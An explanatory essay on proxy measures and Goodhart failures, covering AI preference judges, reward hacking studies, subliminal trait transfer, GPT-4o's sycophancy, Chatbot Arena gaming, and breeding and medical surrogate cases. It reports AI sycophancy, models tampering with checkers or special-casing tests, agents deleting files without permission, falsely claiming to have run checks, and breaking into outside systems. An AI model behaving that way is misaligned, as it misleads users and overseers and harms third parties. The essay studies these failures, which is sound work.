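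The argument depends on preference data being the only thing that counts. If we want to measure something else, such as correctness, an evaluation should not always respect preferences. Suppose a judge picks a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 70% of the time. The theorem then guarantees that any evaluation that respects preferences will repeat the judge's mistake by scoring the wrong answer higher.

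Weighting cases by how often they occur still makes sense when preferences are a poor guide. A developer can keep the weighted average but replace the judge's probability in each case with a gold measure, such as whether the answer is correct. Zhang and Ranganath's result is therefore a good reason to evaluate a model's own outputs on the prompts that matter, but it gives no reason to think the judge is right.

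They also point out that a model trained only on preferred answers does not reach the highest possible win rate, even if it learns those answers perfectly. This fits the gradual improvement from each round of filtered imitation. Methods that optimise win rate directly have no such limit in theory, but in their experiments these methods did worse than expected because they were hard to train.

### Right answers reached by wrong means

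For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the judge with a checker that tests whether the final answer is right. This removes the judge's bias toward long, confident answers. But self-taught reasoning methods such as STaR, which keep a model's explanations when they lead to the right answer, can still teach the model bad reasoning.

More bad explanations pass the check when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the other 60%, writing an explanation to match each guess. If the questions are yes-or-no, half of the guesses pass, and they make up 43% of the training data (30 of every 70 examples). If a guess has only a 2% chance of being right, they make up 3%. Numerical answers are hard to guess, so in Zhang's experiment with grade-school math, many of the flawed solutions that reached the right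 answer probably contained real reasoning with a mistake in it.

Rewarding the reasoning steps can work much better if the developer can check them exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, training with an exact check raised the explanations' true score on unseen problems from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two training runs. With a reward for the outcome alone, 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and the true score hardly changed. But few real tasks allow an exact check of the reasoning, and an inexact check can lead to padded explanations.

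Training records do not show how much cheating a checker misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from automatic checkers and shows that a rising reward can hide a growing share of cheats. Suppose every accepted answer is sound in one case, while a fifth of the same answers are cheats in another. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the training run and all its logs are identical. Telling the cases apart requires further evidence about which answers are correct.

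Even a few missed cheats in the training data can teach a model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* describes a test environment in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its solution. Models learned to tamper from imitation data even when as little as 1% of the examples contained tampering.

### Cheating learned from honest solutions

Removing every cheat from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An honest program would fail that test, and a model could pass it only by adding a special case for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

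The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to make sure its code passed the tests, even if it had to add special cases, and it added them in 28% of its solutions. They used a language-model judge to find and discard these hacks, and also inspected the data by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions, including the reasoning before each program, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking. The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind.

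The reasoning in half of the honest solutions mentioned the test cases. In 32% it included a stated aim of passing them, and in 20% it identified one as wrong. Training on these solutions without the instruction that had prompted such reasoning taught the model to produce it unprompted, which sometimes led to hacking on new problems.

The same filter reduced hacking when the researchers left the instruction in place during training, as the theory of filtered imitation predicts, so this result does not mean that filtering out bad outcomes generally fails. The harm came from training the model to respond to one prompt with solutions written for another. The robot that copied throws aimed at a different target got worse for a similar reason.

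Training on the same solutions without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The training set had only 146 examples, and the researchers did not test whether the reasoning was responsible by removing it. They do not believe this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat on tests. But developers sometimes generate training data with special instructions and then remove the instructions, and checking only the final programs would then miss the problem.

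### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The suspicious reasoning in those solutions was at least visible. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

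Another of their experiments is closer to selecting reasoning by its final answer. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It solved grade-school math problems, and the researchers discarded every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of misalignment. Students trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned replies, some recommending murder, to about 8% of neutral prompts, such as a user saying they felt bored. Students of the control teachers gave misaligned replies to below 1%.

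The love of owls comes from the model that wrote the data, and it does not help a sequence of numbers pass the filter. It is therefore not a side trait in the sense used so far, and making the filter stricter or looser would probably not remove it.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step toward a trait. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher on any data, its weights move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's, except in rare cases where they move at right angles to that direction. The theorem does not give the size of the effect. It is consistent with the finding that traits passed between models with the same or closely matched starting weights but not between unrelated ones. Filtered imitation usually meets the shared-weights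 condition, because developers often retrain the same model that generated the data.

Filtering by content looks like a weak defence against a teacher model passing its traits to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal wrote faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and a student was trained on them. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student sometimes shifts more toward a related trait than toward the teacher's own.

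Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in open models depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

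These results show that the effect is fragile in open models with harmless preferences. They do not establish that it is fragile in the OpenAI models where Cloud and colleagues found their strongest results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also tested only preferences for animals, trees and bands, not misalignment passed on through mathematical reasoning. Until someone repeats that experiment with all the weights trained, a developer has reason to test the model that writes the training data for unwanted traits, as well as check the data.

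## User ratings and public leaderboards in deployed chatbots

Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users what a model can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on real users' ratings, and withdrew it within days.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

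In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, described the training and testing in more detail.

### What changed in the training

OpenAI finishes training a model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

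A small shift in weight from the main signal to user ratings could make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the main signal has 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher.

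The two accounts differ slightly on what was new. According to the first, OpenAI was already shaping its models with user ratings, while according to the second, the update introduced "an additional reward signal" based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings differently or given them less weight, but it doesn't say which.

### Why the tests missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong.

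The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for raising those ratings. The standard evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. The only remaining check was the testers, who had noticed something but hadn't identified it.

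OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The added weight should help if users tire of flattery, but some people may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with them.

### What an outsider can check

ChatGPT users could see the flattery that weekend, and they published many examples. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* points to collections of them and to a change in the system prompt that may have caused the behaviour. The prompt change could be an alternative to the explanation based on ratings, or a second cause. Outsiders could examine that change but not the reward signals, their weights or the A/B results, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the training.

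OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. A news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, is less cautious and reports that the company attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

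Companies keep ratings of this kind internal, but Chatbot Arena collects votes in public. Academics started it in 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

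The computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the formula predicts that A will beat B in 67% of votes, B will beat C in 75%, and A will beat C in 86%, even if no vote has compared A with C. The published score is the logarithm of the strength, rescaled to match Elo ratings.

The prediction about A and C is reliable only if the votes are a fair sample, the mix of tasks stays roughly the same, and enough contests connect all the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the arena met these conditions, using records of 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that 205 of the models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts had also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising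 from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the order of the ranking.

### Publishing the best of many private versions

Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 unreleased models on the arena between January and March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. A company could test many versions and publish only the score of the one it released. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so luck tends to inflate the winning score. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena.

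The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its summary of its simulation that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but its main text says that 20 versions add about 50. LMArena, as the company was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arithmetic supports the objection. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 versions requires only about 27. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

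Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company that enters several versions can still pick one that scored higher by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, so chance may account for part of the gap.

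LMArena argues that any large and lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. New votes do remove luck, the regressional part of the problem, but a version that wins votes through a side trait such as flattery will go on winning them. LMArena's first public reply stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. In response, the programmer Simon Willison raised the related objection that the arena encourages companies to game it if they can quietly discard the other scores.

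### Who receives the votes and prompts

Companies also learn from the arena because they see the prompts visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data, Google 19.2%, models with downloadable weights 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that the share for open models was 40.9% and that the paper had left out models such as Llama. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total and differ mainly over which models count as open.

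Past prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of it. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

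| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. The arena data evidently taught the model something specific to arena-style prompts. The evidence of harm is weak, since the copy with the most arena data lost less accuracy than the one with 30%. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of selecting data by votes, because the arena data differed from the rest in its prompts as well as its answers. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard involves no human voters, so the result doesn't measure how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard.

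### The Llama 4 that voters saw

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the one on the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and also tested the public version, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Wiggers in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

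The gap shows how much a company can gain by tuning a model for voters. The arena measured only which answers people preferred, so the gap doesn't establish that the tuned version was less accurate or useful.

### Correcting for style and tone

The arena's organisers had already tried to separate style from content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction built into the Bradley–Terry calculation. It adjusts for length, as AlpacaEval's correction does, and also for formatting.

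| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After a correction for length and formatting, three models that had shared sixth place ranked as far apart as fourth and eighteenth. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are in standard deviations, as is usual, 0.249 means that an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when the calculation left out length, because answers with lists also tend to be long, and a correction can similarly misattribute the effect of any other feature it omits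 to one it includes.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the factors the leaderboard ranking controls for. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji had almost no effect by themselves (a coefficient of −0.004), so the emoji in Llama 4's replies probably didn't win it votes. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which the researchers attributed to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them.

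These corrections can take away credit that a model deserves. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length also discounts some of the improvement. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that settling the matter would take randomised trials. Votes may also track correctness fairly well despite the biases. Remeli and Hardt argue this in *Correct Looks Better* by comparing rankings based on votes with rankings based on accuracy.

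### How the rankings are used in 2026

In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million. A high Arena rank serves as a credential. For example, *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* lists first place on an Arena coding leaderboard among a new model's results.

Votes also serve directly as training data. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its votes combined with scores for explicit criteria, which lifted one model to second place on Arena's own leaderboard. The same kind of vote both trained and ranked the model, so we can't tell from its rise whether the images got worse in ways that voters overlook. *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses arena scores as a reward for image models, because a score carries more information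 than a simple preference for one image over another.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy of April 2026, openly states what Singh and colleagues had to infer. It lets any company test several private versions of a chatbot and says that Arena shares conversations from those tests to help companies improve their models, but it doesn't say what the companies do with them. Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. If a company gets a score through early access on Arena and then releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. That rule addresses the Llama 4 problem, but a company can still tune its released model to please voters.

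Arena has also started to measure side traits. Since July 2026 it has offered a ranking that gives 25% of the weight to factual accuracy, based on more than 2 million labelled claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that visitors have to switch this correction on. Most of them therefore see a ranking that still depends on preference. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions in which models carried out tasks for users. Arena found that newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks.

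The new measures need checking too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a "steerability" score that originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. A model could earn credit only after making a mistake, so making more mistakes gave it more chances to score. Arena changed the formula in September 2026, after about four months. Using the old score to select training sessions would have favoured conversations that began with a mistake.

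### Do narrow metrics explain misconduct by agents?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) applies the same reasoning to more serious incidents from 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems while pursuing tasks. He argues that companies cause cheating, overconfidence and flattery by relentlessly training models on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores. He suspects a kind of overfitting, in which each round of training for a specific task distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

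The argument fits much of the evidence so far, including OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which links user approval to flattery. Acemoglu also cites an agent that continued an attack after noting that the attack was out of scope, the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

But an agent's reasoning during an incident doesn't show which training reward, if any, produced it. The remark about peers suggests that the agent was influenced by what other agents were doing at the time. An agent may also take a drastic step because its instructions demand a result it can't otherwise deliver. To test Acemoglu's explanation, a company would have to train otherwise identical agents on different measures and give them the same impossible task. He presents the overfitting as a possibility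 and says nobody can know for sure because the models are so opaque.

He proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that work only in a defined field such as law. Limiting a model to one field should limit the damage it can do. It is less clear that simpler measures would help, since a thumbs-up is about as simple as a measure can be, and Arena had to make its steerability score more complex to stop it from rewarding mistakes.

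### No control group, and several changes at once

OpenAI's A/B test compared users' reactions to the new model with those of a control group using the old one, so it can't explain why the new model flattered users. To find out, OpenAI would need to retrain the model without the ratings signal, keeping everything else the same, then repeat this for memory and the fresher data. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own, but its release process had no sycophancy test to compare them. The rollback doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed all the changes together, a day after the new system prompt had altered the model's behaviour.

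The Llama 4 comparison has the same weakness, since the two versions may have differed in many ways besides their appeal to voters.

Disclosure is also selective. OpenAI explained its training after users complained about the flattery, and LMArena released the Llama 4 contests after users had compared the two versions. A side trait that people enjoyed without noticing would also have raised ratings and votes but prompted no complaints, so the public cases probably overrepresent obvious failures.

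## Field evidence from animal breeding and medicine

Animal breeders and medical researchers can often compare a selected or treated group with one they left alone. They also record the outcome they care about, such as deaths, alongside the proxy. This makes Goodhart failures easier to trace in their fields than in chatbots.

### Hens that lay well alone

Egg farmers often keep several hens in a cage, where some hens peck their cage-mates, occasionally to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, to breed hens that could live together. Muir housed each rooster's daughters as a group and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages.

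| Yearly result in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The last row shows eggs per hen that entered the cage, including hens that died. This figure rose 2.6-fold, mostly because hens lived about twice as long. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the death rate of selected hens in shared cages was about the same as that of control hens kept alone (9.1%).

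Conditions may also have changed between generations, and a control line in single-bird cages can't show whether shared cages became safer for other reasons. A later experiment avoided this problem by testing the group-selected hens side by side with the unselected line and a commercial line from the same stock (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014, *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*). The breeding company had selected the commercial line for productivity in single-bird cages.

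In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the unselected hens the fewest. In 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most, and by 58 weeks of age 20% of them had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial hens. Breeding the commercial hens for how many eggs they laid when alone had increased that number but made them much worse at living together.

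The researchers left the hens' beaks intact and the lights bright, while farmers usually trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, so the 89% death rate is not typical of farms. The commercial line also had a different breeding history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring hens individually.

### Why the unit being scored mattered

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, explain the hens' results by separating two effects of a bird's genes. Let D be the effect on its own yield and S the effect on the yield of each cage-mate. In a cage of n birds, its genes contribute

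D + (n − 1) × S

to the total. Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs than average but costs each of her eight cage-mates 5 eggs. She has the best individual score, yet she lowers the cage's output by 20 eggs. A breeder who selects hens like her will get a less productive flock.

If cage-mates are unrelated and the breeder selects birds on their own yield, the change in average yield is proportional to

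Var(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S).

The covariance is negative when birds that do well tend to harm their neighbours. In a cage of nine, a negative covariance one eighth as large as the variance of D cancels all progress, and a larger one makes yield fall. In single-bird cages, S does not affect the score, so aggression changes only through its genetic correlation with laying, as in the formula for correlated response.

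Scoring the whole group avoids this reversal because the group's yield already includes the harm its members do to one another. But it works well only if they are related. When a cage does well, the breeder gives every bird in it the same credit. The accuracy of group selection therefore includes the factor

((n − 1) × k + 1) / n,

where k is how closely the birds are related. For nine birds, the factor is 1/9 if they are unrelated, 1/3 if they are half-sisters, and 1 if they are clones.

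In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013), Muir, Bijma and Schinckel tested how much relatedness matters. They selected two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method for both. In one line, they housed relatives together, 16 to a cage. In the other, no two birds in a cage had the same father. They gave birds that died early a weight of zero.

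When relatives were caged together, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection, compared with 0.13 grams in mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% among the caged relatives and 8.5% in the mixed cages. Estimates of D and S help explain the tenfold difference in weight gain. Var(D) was 24.6 and the covariance was −1.2, so in mixed cages the expression above equals 24.6 − 15 × 1.2, or 6.6. Harm to neighbours therefore cancelled nearly three-quarters of the potential gain. This comparison is the best evidence that grouping itself mattered, because both lines were scored the same way.

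Selecting whole families also leaves fewer families to breed from, which increases inbreeding and limits later progress. The quail researchers therefore recommend selecting individuals while housing them with relatives.

Results under commercial conditions have been less impressive. Ellen and colleagues describe a programme that selected hens by how long their relatives survived in family cages. The selected hens outlived an unselected group by 13 days in one generation and 19 in another, but in a third they died 12 days sooner. The breeders had to mate the hens before most of the survival data came in, so they could select only weakly.

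### More milk and lower fertility

Over decades, dairy breeding reduced cows' fertility as a side effect. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. By 2004, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota kept an unselected herd alongside a selected one under the same management. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected herd, while the selected herd followed the national trends. This rules out changes in feed or management as the main cause.

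Breeders had expected better management to make up for any loss of fertility, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*. Some genetic variants affect both fertility and milk production. For example, *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production* (Kadri, Sahana and colleagues, 2014) reports a missing stretch of DNA, common in Nordic Red cattle, that has opposite effects on the two traits.

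Breeders addressed the problem by adding fertility to the score. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden have done this since 1994 and that the genetic trend in Nordic Holsteins' fertility has improved. Progress is slow because genes usually explain less than 5% of the variation in fertility between cows.

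### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, patients who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* points out that doctors had no firm evidence this prevented sudden death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to the drug or a placebo. Of the 1,498 patients in the comparison of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 432 received encainide and 425 its placebo, while 323 received flecainide and 318 its placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The table shows deaths after an average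 of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The totals, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) also gives, work out to death rates of 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% without them, or about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. The trial assigned the drugs at random, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the gap. The drugs did improve the proxy, since the trial included only patients whose extra beats they could suppress.

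A third drug, moricizine, did no better. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it. The researchers stopped that trial early too.

The extra beats predicted death partly because both can result from a damaged heart, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. The drugs also slow the heart's electrical signal by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. The signal already travels slowly at the edge of damaged tissue, and slowing it further can start a dangerous rhythm.

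A later analysis supports a role for poor blood supply. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after non-Q-wave heart attacks and by 1.7 after Q-wave ones. It interprets this as a sign that the drugs interact with a current shortage of blood rather than with old scars. However, *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect* describes continuing disagreement over whether the drugs killed by disturbing the heart's rhythm or by weakening its pumping. The deaths in the table are compatible with both explanations.

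This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure, because the extra beats were linked with death but treating them did not have the expected effect. The result also depends on the patient, since *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide has a good safety record in suitable patients without this kind of heart disease.

### How medicine validates a substitute

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a *surrogate endpoint*. It saves time because they can measure heartbeats or tumours long before they can count deaths. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Researchers usually state Prentice's criteria as four conditions.

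| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | P(T given Z) ≠ P(T) |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | P(S given Z) ≠ P(S) |
| The surrogate predicts the true outcome | P(T given S) ≠ P(T) |
| Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome | P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S) |

*Informed decision‐making* explains that Prentice's original version used the rate of deaths or other events over time. The fourth condition is the most demanding because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. The extra beats do not meet this condition for the heart drugs. If the drugs had affected deaths only through the extra beats, suppressing the beats should have reduced deaths, so the additional deaths must have had another cause.

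The fourth condition is hard to check. Researchers often look for a treatment effect that is no longer statistically significant after they account for the surrogate, but a small trial can produce that result because it has too little data. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that unmeasured causes of both the surrogate and the outcome can distort the test's result. A treatment can also improve a surrogate that predicts better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. The 2024 reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

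Researchers now often distinguish two kinds of surrogacy. *Patient-level* surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the true outcome. *Trial-level* surrogacy means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true outcome. A doctor who chooses a treatment by its effect on the surrogate needs trial-level surrogacy.

Suppose three trials each compare a new cancer drug with the same standard treatment. The surrogate is whether the tumour disappears, and the true outcome is whether the patient survives five years.

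| Treatment | Tumour disappears | Survive if it disappears | Survive if it remains | Survive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| Drug A | 40% | 88% | 28% | 52% |
| Drug B | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Drug C | 60% | 76% | 16% | 52% |

With every treatment, patients whose tumour disappears are 60 percentage points more likely to survive. Within each treatment group, the correlation between disappearance and survival is between 0.55 and 0.60, which is high for two yes-or-no measures.

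Compared with the standard treatment, drugs A, B and C raise the share of tumours that disappear by 10, 20 and 30 points, and change survival by +4, −2 and +4 points. The correlation between these two sets of effects is zero. If the drugs had worked only by making tumours disappear, survival would have risen by 6, 12 and 18 points. But B and C have side effects that lower survival by 14 points whether or not the tumour disappears. A doctor who chose between A and B by how often tumours disappear would pick B, even though more patients survive on A.

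Something similar happens in breast cancer treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes how a tumour's disappearance after drug treatment before surgery strongly predicts the patient's survival, but the effects of new treatments on disappearance have not carried over to survival in randomised trials.

Checking trial-level surrogacy takes many trials, because each provides only one pair of effects. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* gives a minimum of ten. The researchers had only two large trials of childhood leukaemia, so they divided the hospitals by region into 28 smaller units. This gives more data points, but they cover far fewer kinds of treatment than 28 separate trials might.

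### Health cost in place of health need

A proxy can also do harm when developers use it as a model's training label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. It predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year. At the hospital they studied, patients with predicted costs in the top 3% automatically qualified for a care program.

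The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. The program did not use race as an input. The bias came from using cost as the label. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care. Selecting patients by cost therefore also selected for a side trait, access to care.

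The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

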